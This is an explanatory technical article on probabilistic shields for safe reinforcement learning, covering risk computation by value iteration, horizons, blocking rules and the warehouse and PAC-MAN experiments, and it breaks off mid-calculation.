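# Probabilistic shielding for sequential decisions: why checking every action's risk does not scale

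## What a probabilistic shield does

A probabilistic shield is a safety component for systems that make a sequence of decisions, such as robots, vehicles and game-playing programs. It sits between the decision-maker, usually called the agent, and the environment. The shield estimates the probability that each available action will lead to something unsafe, and it blocks the actions for which that probability is too high. The idea comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems from mathematical models. Researchers have developed it mainly for reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error and some errors can do damage.

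### Decisions in sequence

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) tests one of the first probabilistic shields for learning agents on a fork-lift robot in a warehouse. The robot carries packages from the shelves to the exit while other vehicles move through the same corridors. Some corridors are too narrow for two vehicles to pass, and the area near the exit is crowded because every vehicle delivers there. The setting is difficult because each choice shapes the next one. Turning into a narrow corridor does no harm in itself, but it may leave the robot facing another vehicle with no room to get out of the way.

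The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states (here, the positions of all the vehicles), a set of actions and, for each state *s* and action *a*, a probability distribution *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) over the next state *s′*. The distribution accounts for whatever the agent does not control, such as the movements of the other vehicles. Some states are unsafe, which in the warehouse means collisions.

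A very small warehouse example, with invented numbers, shows how the parts work together. The robot is at a crossing with a package to deliver to the dock, and the run ends when it reaches the dock or collides.

| Robot's position | Action | Next state and its probability |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing | Cross | Dock 0.95, collision 0.05 |
| Crossing | Wait | Crossing 0.99, collision 0.01 |
| Crossing | Take the side aisle | Side aisle 1 |
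| Side aisle | Creep | Dock 0.98, collision 0.02 |
| Side aisle | Rush | Dock 0.80, collision 0.20 |

A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. It may be random, such as "cross three times out of ten, otherwise take the aisle". The risk of an action is the probability of reaching an unsafe state after taking it. This probability depends on the horizon, which is the number of future steps over which the risk counts. The side aisle carries no risk over one step but some over two. The risk also depends on what the agent does afterwards. The aisle is fairly safe if the robot then creeps but a bad choice if it rushes, so to calculate the risk we have to assume either the safest possible later behaviour or the behaviour of the agent's current policy.

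In reinforcement learning, the agent starts without a good policy. It acts, receives a numerical reward after each step, and adjusts its policy to collect as much reward as possible over time. Jansen and colleagues' robot earned 20 points for loading a package, 20 for delivering it and 500 for finishing the job, and it lost one point for each step and 500 for a collision. A learner also has to try actions that do not look best at the moment to discover what works, and this robot picked a random action about one step in twenty. A random turn into an oncoming vehicle is harmless in a simulator but dangerous in a real warehouse, which is why a shield is desirable there from the first day of training.

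### The classical shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields to reinforcement learning, building on a 2015 proposal for enforcing safety rules on running systems. Its non-probabilistic shield permits an action only if the agent can still avoid every unsafe state afterwards, whatever the environment does.

This requires planning ahead, as their example of a hot-water tank shows. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in up to two litres a second, the outflow may drop to zero, and the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds after each switch. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. The tank is still safe at 94 litres, but if the valve opened then, full inflow with no outflow could bring the tank to its limit by the time the valve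 could close.

Alshiekh and colleagues find such limits automatically by treating the problem as a game against the environment. The algorithm first marks all the unsafe states. It then marks every state in which, whatever the agent does, the environment can respond in a way that leads to a marked state, and it repeats this step until it finds no more states to mark. The unmarked states form the winning region. The shield allows an action if all its possible outcomes lie in that region. By construction, each state in the region has at least one such action, so an agent that starts there always has an allowed action.

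With this shield, the agent never violates the safety rule, in training or afterwards. The shield also forbids only actions that could lead to a violation. Later authors call this second property permissiveness, meaning how much of the agent's own behaviour a shield leaves unchanged. The method needs a model, but only a coarse one that lists which outcomes are possible, without their probabilities. In one experiment, a simulated car learned to drive around a block. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still hitting walls at the end of training.

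Both properties hold only as far as the model is accurate. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) stress in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a shield cannot protect against safety-relevant aspects of the world that its model omits.

### Before or after the agent's choice

A shield can intervene before or after the agent chooses an action. If it intervenes before, it gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. Alshiekh and colleagues call this preemptive shielding; it is also called pre-shielding or action masking. If it intervenes after, it checks the agent's choice and replaces it with a safe action if the choice is unsafe. This is called post-posed shielding, or post-shielding.

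For the learning algorithm, the difference is mostly practical. A list of safe actions leaves the final choice to the agent, but the algorithm must be able to accept the list. Some common algorithms have versions that can. Checking the action after the agent proposes it works with almost any algorithm, and even with a finished policy that nobody intends to retrain, and the agent needs no information about the shield. However, the agent may propose one action and receive the reward for another, which interferes with its learning. Alshiekh and colleagues reduce this problem by letting the agent rank several actions. The shield executes the highest-ranked safe action and chooses one itself only if none of the ranked actions is safe. In one of their grid worlds, the agent found the best path only with a shield that accepted three ranked actions and gave no penalty for corrections.

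The difference matters more for computation. Listing the safe actions requires checking every action in the current state, while a check after the choice requires checking only the chosen action and having one safe substitute in case it fails. According to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), the work of masking discrete actions is proportional to their number, while the work of replacing an unsafe action with a ready-made failsafe action need not grow with that number. This difference is hard to see in the classical shield, because solving the game in advance already determines which states are safe.

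### From certainty to probability

In the small warehouse, the classical shield forbids every action at the crossing because each can lead to a collision. Crossing and waiting can both end in one, and the side aisle leads to a place where both creeping and rushing can end in one too. The shield forbids the side aisle even though creeping down it succeeds 98 times in 100, while rushing succeeds only 80 times.

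Real settings are often like this. A delivery drone cannot rule out a collision with another aircraft that behaves erratically, and sensors and brakes occasionally fail. A model that omits these events is too optimistic, while a shield based on a model in which they always happen at the worst moment would allow almost no actions. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) note in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that classical shields block any action that could later lead to a bad state, however small the probability, and so may block most actions.

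Jansen and colleagues responded by treating safety as a matter of degree. Their shield computes how likely each action is to lead to a collision, assuming the safest possible behaviour afterwards, and blocks actions that are too risky compared with the safest one available. Over the first 300 training episodes, the robot successfully completed 16 per cent of episodes without a shield and 71 per cent with a shield at the eight crossings nearest the exit. Its average scores were −186 and 420 respectively.

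A probabilistic shield also needs a horizon, the number of future steps over which it counts risk. A robot that waits at the crossing for 100 steps, at a risk of 0.01 per step, has a 63 per cent chance of a collision, and if it waits for ever a collision is practically certain. Nearly everything looks unsafe over an unlimited future, so most probabilistic shields use a fixed horizon. Jansen and colleagues used ten steps, which was not always enough. In their other test, the arcade game PAC-MAN, the shielded player won almost no games in the largest maze because the four ghosts pursuing it could still encircle it.

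Allowing a small risk can improve performance. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated drone to deliver packages between buildings, with a 5 per cent chance in each cell that the wind would push it off course. They capped the risk of a crash within 20 steps at 0, 3 or 5 per cent, again assuming the safest later behaviour. The zero-risk shield sent the drone on a long detour around the buildings. Under the other two caps, the drone flew between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls, and it learned faster and earned more reward than with the zero-risk shield or no shield. The shorter route led to more crashes in training than under the zero cap.

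### Penalties and cost limits

Two more familiar ways to make a learning agent careful don't do what a shield does. The simplest is to subtract points for unsafe outcomes. Suppose that crossing earns the warehouse robot one point more than creeping down the aisle, because it is quicker. Crossing also adds 0.03 to the probability of a collision, so the penalty for a collision has to exceed 1/0.03, or about 33 points, before the aisle becomes the better choice. In a real task, nobody knows these numbers in advance. *ROSARL* (2023) notes that penalties that are too small produce unsafe behaviour, while penalties that are too large can slow learning down. The agent also learns from a penalty only after something has gone wrong. The unshielded robot of Jansen and colleagues lost 500 points at every collision and still failed in most of its training episodes. A shield acts on the action itself,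 whatever the rewards are. Shields and penalties can work well together. In a simulated flying task, Krasowski and colleagues got the best results by replacing unsafe actions and also penalising the agent for proposing them. But *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) cautions that even then the trained policy is not guaranteed to always produce safe actions, which is a reason to leave the shield on.

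The other alternative is constrained reinforcement learning, in which the agent maximises reward while keeping some cost below a limit. A common version, set out in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), limits the expected number of visits to unsafe states, with later visits counting for less. Because the limit applies to an average, if the warehouse robot may collide in at most 3 per cent of runs, it can cross in one run out of three and creep down the aisle in the other two, since 0.05/3 + 2 × 0.02/3 = 0.03. A shield that blocks any action with a risk above 3 per cent would never let it cross. Such a shield can also allow behaviour that the cost limit forbids, because the risks of individually acceptable actions can add up to an unacceptable total. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, with a suitably chosen cost,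 meeting a cost limit implies meeting a probability limit, but not the reverse. A cost limit does not check each action before the agent takes it. The agent has to learn to respect the limit, and it may break it many times while learning.

### Three questions for any shield

A shield's designer has to decide how to compute risk, which risks to block, and what to do if no action passes. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) presents a design that specifies all three.

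They compute risk by model checking, deriving the probability of an event from a formal model, either exactly or within a stated error. Their shield measures risk over a fixed number of steps and assumes the agent will act as safely as possible later. It needs to know in advance only which transitions are possible, and it estimates their probabilities from the agent's experience. Others work without such a model and train a risk predictor, a function that estimates the danger directly. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) do this for whole stretches of behaviour at a time in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*.

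The blocking rule determines which actions are allowed, given these risks. Brorholt and colleagues allow every action whose risk is at most a fixed threshold. Jansen and colleagues instead compare each action's risk with that of the safest action, as in the warehouse example.

If no action passes the risk test, the shield needs a fallback. Brorholt and colleagues then allow only the actions whose risk is close to the lowest available. For a drone or a vehicle, the designer might prefer a fixed manoeuvre such as landing or braking. Even the small warehouse needs a fallback. With a two-step horizon and a threshold of half a per cent, all three actions at the crossing fail the test, and waiting is one of them, so the robot cannot avoid the problem by doing nothing.

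## Computing the risk of every action

The fork-lift robot's shield uses risks that can be computed from a model before the robot takes its first step. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues first described the method in *Shielded Decision-Making in MDPs* (2018), and the final version appeared as *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (2020). The method has five steps: learning how the other vehicles behave, building a model that contains only what matters for safety, marking the unsafe states, computing for each action the lowest achievable probability of reaching one of those states, and storing the results in a table.

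### Learning how the others move

Collisions in the warehouse depend on the other vehicles, so the model needs probabilities for their movements. Jansen and colleagues describe the warehouse as a graph with crossings as nodes and corridors as edges. The learning algorithm controls one vehicle, the avatar. The others are called adversaries, but they move according to fixed probabilities, unlike the worst-case opponents of the classical shield.

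To estimate these probabilities, the researchers watch each adversary in small training arenas and count its choices. A separate count for every possible position of the avatar would take far too much data. They therefore group the avatar's positions into zones as seen from the adversary, such as near or far, north or south. For each corridor and each zone, they count how often the adversary took that corridor while the avatar was in that zone. If *h*(*v*, *w*, *c*) is the number of times the adversary went from node *v* to node *w* with the avatar in zone *c*, the estimated probability of that move is

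*B*(*w* | *v*, *c*) = *h*(*v*, *w*, *c*) / Σ<sub>*u*</sub> *h*(*v*, *u*, *c*),

where the sum runs over all the nodes *u* next to *v*. Suppose a vehicle has stood at a junction 200 times while the avatar was close by to the north, and went north 150 times and east 50 times. The model then gives it a probability of 0.75 of going north and 0.25 of going east.

The 2018 version suggests using Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, to work out how many observations are enough. By that bound, about 740 observations put a single frequency within five percentage points of the true value with 95 per cent confidence. Zones make this number attainable by pooling many positions into one count. A zone such as "near and to the north" also means the same thing on any map, so behaviour learned in a small arena can be used directly in a model of a large one. Using zones assumes that the adversary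 reacts in the same way to every position within a zone, which can introduce errors into the model.

### A model that leaves out the rewards

The next step combines the learned behaviour with the map of the actual warehouse or maze. Each state of the resulting MDP records where every agent is and whose turn it is to move. On the avatar's turn, each corridor leading out of its crossing is an action, and the chosen move always succeeds. The adversaries then move one after another, at random, with the learned probabilities.

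The model contains no packages, no rewards and, in the PAC-MAN version, no dots. These affect the score but not what counts as a collision. Leaving them out makes the model far smaller, because each dot is either present or eaten, and so every additional dot doubles the number of states. For the classic PAC-MAN maze with four ghosts, Jansen and colleagues put the safety model at roughly 10<sup>12</sup> states and the full model at 10<sup>50</sup>. A rough calculation gives similar numbers. If the player and the four ghosts can each stand on any of 250 squares, they have 250<sup>5</sup>, or about 10<sup>12</sup>, joint positions. Adding 126 dots would multiply that by 2<sup>126</sup>, or about 10<sup>38</sup>.

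The omission also lets the agent discover the rewards while it learns, because the shield does not depend on them. Leaving things out is harmless only if they do not affect how the adversaries move.

*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) shows how a program generates such a model from a short description of the rules. The program starts from the initial state, adds every state that some action can lead to, and continues until it finds no new states. Even the paper's example, a children's game called Orchard in which the players pick fruit before a raven arrives, has around 22,500 states.

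The designer then marks the unsafe states, which here are the collisions. Rules about time or order can be handled the same way. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains that a requirement such as "reach the target within 30 minutes" can become part of the model if each state also records the information needed to check it, in this case the time elapsed. Breaking the rule then means entering an unsafe state, and the rest of the method stays the same.

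### The recursion

Suppose a robot has to get from Start to a goal, and can set off by taking a corridor, crossing a yard or jumping off a loading ramp. The run ends when the robot reaches the goal or crashes. The numbers are again invented.

| Place | Action | Next state and its probability |
|---|---|---|
| Start | corridor | Corridor 0.99, crash 0.01 |
| Start | yard | Yard 1 |
| Start | jump | Goal 0.70, crash 0.30 |
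| Corridor | fast | Goal 0.90, crash 0.10 |
| Corridor | slow | Goal 0.98, crash 0.02 |
| Yard | drive on | Goal 0.95, crash 0.05 |

Let *V*(*s*) be the lowest probability of a crash that any policy can achieve from state *s*, and let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the lowest probability that is still achievable once the robot has chosen action *a* there. The two quantities define each other:

*V*(*s*) = 1 if *s* is unsafe, and otherwise *V*(*s*) = min<sub>*a*</sub> *Q*(*s*, *a*)

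*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ<sub>*s′*</sub> *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s′*)

An action's risk is the average risk of the states it may lead to, weighted by the probability of reaching each one. A state's risk is the risk of its safest action. *V* is 0 at the goal because the run ends there.

In this example the calculation can run backwards from the end. In the corridor, going fast has a risk of 0.10 and going slowly 0.02, so *V*(Corridor) = 0.02. The yard offers no choice, and *V*(Yard) = 0.05. The three actions at Start then have the following risks:

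- *Q*(Start, corridor) = 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0298
- *Q*(Start, yard) = 1 × 0.05 = 0.05
- *Q*(Start, jump) = 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0 = 0.30

The corridor is the safest first move, and *V*(Start) = 0.0298. A check that looked only one step ahead would have rated the yard safer, because the robot can enter it without risk, while the corridor has a small risk at the entrance.

Some policies choose actions at random. Heck and colleagues define the risk of a random choice as the average of the risks of its actions, so it can be computed from the same figures. A robot that tosses a coin between the corridor and the jump has a risk of (0.0298 + 0.30)/2, or about 0.165.

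### Value iteration

Working backwards requires calculating each state's risk after the risks of the states it leads to. Many models have no order that allows this. In the earlier warehouse example, a robot that waits at the crossing is usually still there afterwards, so the crossing's risk depends on itself.

The usual solution is value iteration, which *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) traces to Richard Bellman. The algorithm sets *V* to 1 in the unsafe states and to 0 everywhere else. It then recalculates every state's value from the recursion, using the old values on the right-hand side, and repeats this until the values stop changing. For the robot at Start, the first round gives 0.02 for the corridor and 0.05 for the yard, the second gives 0.0298 for Start, and the third changes nothing. At the warehouse crossing, the values after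 successive rounds are 0, 0.01, 0.0199 and 0.02, after which they stay the same. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021), model-checking tools use value iteration more than any other method because it is fast and can handle large models.

The calculation starts from zero because the recursion can have more than one solution. For example, if the robot can park in a bay forever at no risk, the recursion for that bay reduces to *V*(bay) = *V*(bay), which is true of any number. Starting from zero leads to the lowest solution, which is the correct one.

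When the calculation starts from zero, the values in larger models often creep up towards the true risk without reaching it, so a program that stops early underestimates the danger. One remedy is to run a second calculation that starts at 1 in every state except those known to be permanently safe. At the warehouse crossing, this sequence goes 1, 0.05, 0.02. The true risk always lies between the two sequences, so the program can stop when the gap is small enough. Before starting the second calculation, the program must search the graph for states where the agent can remain safe indefinitely, such as the parking bay, because their upper values would otherwise stay at 1. The upper value is safer for a shield to use, because any remaining error makes an action look more dangerous than it is. MASA's *Probabilistic Shielding*, a software module that implements a 2025 method by Edwin Hamel-De le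 Court, Francesco Belardinelli and Alexander Goodall, uses upper bounds of this kind.

Existing model checkers can compute these risks, so a designer does not have to program the calculation. Jansen and colleagues used Storm, a free model checker, and described their mazes in the input language of PRISM, another model checker. In that language, the query `Pmin=? [ F<=10 "crash" ]` returns the minimum probability, over all policies, of a crash within ten steps.

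### The horizon

The "ten steps" in that query correspond to ten rounds of value iteration. After *h* rounds, the value of a state is exactly the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within *h* steps. Writing this as *V<sub>h</sub>*, the recursion for the states that are not unsafe becomes

*V<sub>h</sub>*(*s*) = min<sub>*a*</sub> Σ<sub>*s′*</sub> *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *V*<sub>*h*−1</sub>(*s′*), with *V*<sub>0</sub>(*s*) = 0.

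Stopping at a fixed horizon therefore answers a narrower question exactly, so it needs no upper bounds. In the work of Jansen and colleagues, a short horizon kept the risks from all approaching 1. It also limited the effect of errors in the learned behaviour, which add up over time, and reduced the computation, because it excluded vehicles too far away to arrive in time. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests choosing the horizon to match something real, such as the mission length, the battery life or the time a safety procedure takes.

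If the horizon is too short, the computed risks can mislead. In the warehouse example, crossing has a risk of 0.05, the side aisle has a risk of 0.02 if the robot creeps, and each step of waiting has a risk of 0.01. With a horizon of three steps, waiting has a computed risk of 0.0199, slightly lower than the aisle's. This figure assumes that the robot waits twice and then enters the aisle just as the horizon ends, so the danger in the aisle isn't counted. But the shield recomputes the risks over a new three-step horizon at every step and gets the same figures, so a robot that always took the action with the lowest computed risk would keep waiting until something hit it. With a horizon of four steps, the risk of waiting rises to 0.0297 and the aisle is clearly better.

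### What the agent does afterwards

Every figure so far assumes that the robot behaves as safely as possible afterwards, so the corridor's risk is 0.0298 only if the robot goes slowly there. A reinforcement learner may well learn to go fast, because arriving sooner earns more reward. The next table shows how the risks at Start change with the robot's behaviour in the corridor.

| Action at Start | Always slow | Fast half the time | Always fast |
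|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 0.0298 | 0.0694 | 0.109 |
| yard | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| jump | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The assumption affects the order of the risks as well as their size. If the robot goes fast more than about a quarter of the time, the yard is safer than the corridor, but the shield still ranks the corridor as safest.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which the difference builds up. An agent takes four steps, and at each one it can choose a harmless action or one with a 10 per cent chance of disaster. The calculated risk of the dangerous action is 10 per cent at every step, because the agent could choose the harmless one from then on. If the agent chooses the dangerous action all four times, the probability of disaster is 1 − 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 34 per cent. Heck and colleagues conclude that a shield that evaluates actions one at a time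 by such figures gives no guarantee about the run as a whole.

Jansen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and consider the opposite assumption, that the agent will make the worst possible choice at every later step. The "always fast" column of the table shows the resulting risks. Each is an upper bound, since nothing the agent does later can make the risk higher, but it is very pessimistic. A limit of 4 per cent, which the corridor meets under the safest behaviour, would rule out all three actions at Start.

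There are still good reasons to assume the safest behaviour. The figures do not depend on the agent's policy, which changes constantly during training, so one calculation works for all of training and for any other agent in the same environment. The shield can also enforce the assumption. Once the robot has entered the corridor, the shield can block "fast" if necessary and leave only "slow". So 0.0298 is the risk to which the shield can still hold the robot after it takes the corridor, but it is a poor forecast of what an unrestrained robot will do.

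Jansen and colleagues also prove that the risks in the shielded model are the same as in the original one. The minimum risk depends only on the safest actions, and their shield never blocks the safest action in any state. A program can therefore calculate the risks for each state separately. If the risk in one state depended on which actions the shield blocks in other states, the construction would be circular.

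### The table

The result is a table with a row for each state in which the agent has to decide, listing the risk of each action. While the agent is running, the shield finds the row for the current state and applies its blocking rule, which in this case compares each action's risk with the lowest in the row. This requires no further model checking. Because the table contains the risks and not just "allowed" or "blocked", an operator can make the rule stricter or looser at any time without recalculating anything. In their videos of the game, Jansen and colleagues coloured the possible moves green, orange or red according to risk, and they point out that a human player could use the colours as a guide.

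*TEMPEST* (Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that produces such tables automatically, and includes a sample from a warehouse with two robots. The sample lists the probability of staying safe, which is 1 minus the risk. In one row, the robot is in the second column of the grid and may go east, with a probability of 0.9, or west, with a probability of 1. For a shield that acts after the agent's choice, the tool produces a different table, which lists the action to execute for each action the agent might propose. In the same position, the shield replaces "east" with "west" and leaves "west" unchanged. Pranger and colleagues used a horizon of 14 steps in warehouse models with between 5,184 and 186,624 states.

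### The PAC-MAN experiment

The classic maze, with four ghosts, has 10<sup>12</sup> states. Jansen and colleagues could not check them all at once, so they split the work into many model-checking problems of around a million states each. They ran these on an ordinary desktop processor with four cores.

The player earned 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and lost one point per step and 500 for being caught. The researchers learned the behaviour of each ghost from the original game in small mazes. They then trained a player for 300 games in each test maze, once with and once without a shield that looked ten steps ahead. The shield became more lenient whenever the player stopped making progress. The table gives the results from the 2020 version, averaged over the training games, with build times for a single core.

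| Maze and number of ghosts | Model-checking calls | Build time | Score without / with shield | Games won without / with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, one ghost | 5,912 | 10 minutes | −360 / 535 | 4% / 84% |
| 17 × 6, two ghosts | 5,841 | 18 minutes | −196 / 254 | 4% / 40% |
| 17 × 10, three ghosts | 51,732 | 1 hour | −221 / −41 | 1% / 7% |
| 27 × 25, four ghosts | 269,426 | 5½ hours | −129 / 340 | 0% / 0% |

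The shield raised the score in every maze, but its effect on the number of wins fell steeply as the mazes and the number of ghosts grew. In the largest maze, the score rose by almost 470 points while the win rate stayed at zero, because the shielded player survived longer and collected more dots before being caught. A game ended only when the player cleared the maze or got caught, so practically every game in that maze ended with a 500-point penalty. To average 340 points despite this penalty, the shielded player must have collected at least 84 dots per game, whereas the unshielded player's average of −129 requires only about 38.

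The ten-step horizon is too short to keep the ghosts from encircling the player. By the time the shield calculates a high risk, the player may have no way out. Every action is then dangerous, and the shield can only pick the least risky one. The win rate is also a much harder test than the shield's ten-step calculation, because the player must survive far more than ten steps to clear a large maze.

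The comparison somewhat overstates the shield's benefit, because the unshielded player was weak. It considered only the distance to the nearest dot, whether a collision with a ghost was imminent, and whether a ghost was one step away. The researchers call it a basic reflex controller. A player that could see farther would have avoided some of the collisions without a shield. The individual percentages should also be treated with some caution, because the 2018 version reports a maze of the same size with one ghost and the same number of model-checking calls, but there the shielded player won 52 per cent of its training games instead of 84.

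That earlier version also tested the players after training, in ten games per maze. In four mazes with one ghost, the shielded player won eight to ten games and the unshielded player won one to six. With three ghosts, the shielded player won one game and the unshielded player none. With four ghosts, neither won a game, but the shielded player's average score was 397 and the unshielded player's was −167. Ten games are too few to estimate win rates precisely, but the pattern is the same as in training.

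### The warehouse experiment

Jansen and colleagues varied how much of the warehouse floor the shield covered. They calculated risks only for the crossings nearest the exit and left the robot's actions unrestricted elsewhere. The robot's inputs were whether it was loaded, its distances to the next package and the exit, and whether another vehicle was one or three steps away. An episode succeeded if the robot delivered all its packages without a collision.

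| Crossings with a shield | Average score | Successful episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −186 | 16% |
| 2 | −28 | 31% |
| 4 | 303 | 59% |
| 8 | 420 | 71% |

Shielding two crossings nearly doubled the success rate, and going from two to four brought the largest gain in score. Jansen and colleagues found that shielding more than eight made very little difference. A shield may therefore need risk figures for only a small part of the model, if the designer knows where the dangerous places are. With eight crossings shielded, 29 per cent of the training episodes still ended in a collision. Covering more of the floor hardly helped, so most of these collisions probably had other causes, such as the ten-step horizon, the risks that the blocking rule allows or mistakes in the learned behaviour of the other vehicles. The experiment does not show how much each contributed.

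## Choosing which risks to block

Which actions the robot may take depends on the blocking rule as well as the risks. Assuming the safest later behaviour, the risks at Start are 0.0298 for the corridor, 0.05 for the yard and 0.30 for the jump, and those in the corridor are 0.02 for going slowly and 0.10 for going fast.

### Thresholds and margins

The simplest rule is a fixed threshold *θ*. The shield allows action *a* in state *s* if

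*Q*(*s*, *a*) ≤ *θ*.

With *θ* = 0.05, the robot may take the corridor or the yard but may not jump, and in the corridor it must go slowly. The threshold means the same thing in every state, and the shield can check an action without looking at the alternatives. But because it ignores the alternatives, with *θ* = 0.10 it lets the robot go fast in the corridor even though going slowly is five times safer, and with *θ* = 0.02 it blocks all three actions at Start.

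Jansen and colleagues avoid an empty set by comparing each action with the safest one. Their rule has a parameter *δ* between 0 and 1, and it allows an action if

*δ* × *Q*(*s*, *a*) ≤ *V*(*s*),

where *V*(*s*) is the lowest risk available in that state. In other words, an action's risk may be at most 1/*δ* times the lowest. With *δ* = 1 only the safest actions pass, and with *δ* = 0 everything does. At Start, *δ* = 0.5 keeps the yard, because half of 0.05 is 0.025, which is below 0.0298. *δ* = 0.7 blocks it, because 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. The jump passes only if *δ* is below about 0.1.

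This relative rule suits situations in which every option is dangerous and the shield can only steer the agent towards the less dangerous ones. But because the rule depends only on the ratio between risks, it is stricter when the agent is safe than when it is in danger. If the safest action has a risk of one in a million, *δ* = 0.5 blocks an action with a risk of three in a million. If the safest action has a risk of 0.5, the same setting allows an action that is certain to cause a crash. And if some action carries no risk, the rule blocks every action that carries any, unless *δ* is 0.

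An additive margin *κ* looks at the difference instead of the ratio:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ≤ *V*(*s*) + *κ*.

The yard is 0.0202 riskier than the corridor, so a margin of 0.03 allows it and a margin of 0.01 blocks it. This rule also always leaves at least one action available, and it still works when the lowest risk is zero. The next table compares the three rules on the example.

| Rule | Setting | Allowed at Start | Allowed in the corridor |
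|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | *θ* = 0.05 | corridor, yard | slow |
| Fixed threshold | *θ* = 0.10 | corridor, yard | slow, fast |
| Relative | *δ* = 0.5 | corridor, yard | slow |
| Relative | *δ* = 0.7 | corridor | slow |
| Additive | *κ* = 0.01 | corridor | slow |
| Additive | *κ* = 0.10 | corridor, yard | slow, fast |

### When no action passes

If every action fails the threshold *θ*, the fallback of Brorholt and colleagues applies the additive rule and allows every action within *κ* of the safest. Lowering *θ* can therefore make the shield more lenient. With *θ* = 0.03, only the corridor passes at Start. If *θ* is lowered to 0.02, no action passes, and the fallback with *κ* = 0.03 allows both the corridor and the yard. Setting *κ* to zero removes this effect, because the fallback then allows only the safest action.

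A shield that acts after the agent's choice also needs a rule for replacing a blocked action. If several actions are equally safe, Heck and colleagues keep the agent's relative preferences among them. Suppose an agent gives two equally safe actions probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and a blocked action the remaining 0.6. After the correction, the two safe actions have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. If the agent gave both safe actions zero probability, the shield picks between them at random.

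### Changing the odds instead of blocking

All the rules so far either allow an action or block it. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, change the probabilities with which the agent picks its actions. If the policy picks action *a* with probability *π*(*a* | *s*), the shielded policy picks it with probability

*π*<sup>+</sup>(*a* | *s*) = *π*(*a* | *s*) × *P*(safe | *s*, *a*) / *P<sub>π</sub>*(safe | *s*).

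The denominator is the policy's average probability of being safe in that state. Actions safer than this average become more likely, and the others become less likely.

Suppose the robot at Start picks each of its three actions with probability 1/3, and the shield calculates the probability of being safe as 1 minus the risk in the table.

| Action | Probability of being safe | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
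| corridor | 0.9702 | 33.3% | 37.0% |
| yard | 0.95 | 33.3% | 36.3% |
| jump | 0.70 | 33.3% | 26.7% |

The robot still jumps more than a quarter of the time, and the average risk falls only from 12.7 to 10.9 per cent. The effect is even weaker on a policy that strongly prefers the dangerous action. A robot that jumps nine times out of ten, and splits the rest of its choices equally among the other actions, still jumps 87 per cent of the time after the correction. A robot that always jumps will keep doing so, because the formula can only redistribute probability among actions the policy already takes.

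Yang and colleagues prove that the shielded policy is at least as safe as the original in every state, according to the shield's own safety model. The proof does not limit how risky the shielded policy can be in absolute terms. The result also depends on how far ahead the model looks. A shield with a one-step model would push the robot slightly towards the yard.

Someone might accept such a mild correction for two reasons. First, the method can use uncertain information directly. In the paper's driving example, a camera system puts the probability of an obstacle ahead at 0.8, and accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. A shield that needs a yes or no from its sensors would have to round the 0.8 up to 1. Second, the designer does not need a full model of the environment, because Yang and colleagues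 write the safety rules in ProbLog, a programming language for logic with probabilities.

Reweighting also helps during training. When an ordinary shield rejects an action, many learning algorithms keep adjusting the original policy as if the shield did not exist, and may settle on a poor policy as a result. The reweighting formula is smooth, so the algorithm can calculate how a small change in the policy affects what the agent does after the correction and adjust the shielded policy directly. Yang and colleagues also add a penalty that grows as the shielded policy becomes less safe. In their tests, the penalty and reweighting together led to fewer violations than either alone.

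The experiments compared the method with an unshielded learner and with a shield that rejects actions outright, in a star-collecting game, a version of PAC-MAN and a car-racing simulator. With noisy sensors, the method led to 51 per cent fewer violations during training than no shield and 24.5 per cent fewer than the rejecting shield, with slightly higher rewards than both. Rejecting actions outright depends on accurate risk estimates, and in the racing simulator the rejecting shield caused 18 per cent more violations than no shield, even with perfect sensors. The sensors reported where the grass was but not the car's momentum, so the shield's risk estimates were confident but wrong. The method only changes the odds of each action, so the agent could still learn to correct for these errors.

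Looking further ahead improved safety, but computation time grew quickly. In the PAC-MAN version, looking three steps ahead instead of one cut the normalised number of violations from 0.82 to 0.57 and raised the time per evaluation from 0.01 to 0.66 seconds. With four steps, one evaluation took 27 seconds.

### Why a run can exceed the limit

Suppose the robot's owner wants at most 10 per cent of runs to end in a crash, and sets a fixed threshold of *θ* = 0.10. At Start the corridor passes easily, with a risk of 0.0298. In the corridor, going fast has a risk of exactly 0.10, so it passes too. A robot that makes both choices crashes with probability

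0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.109,

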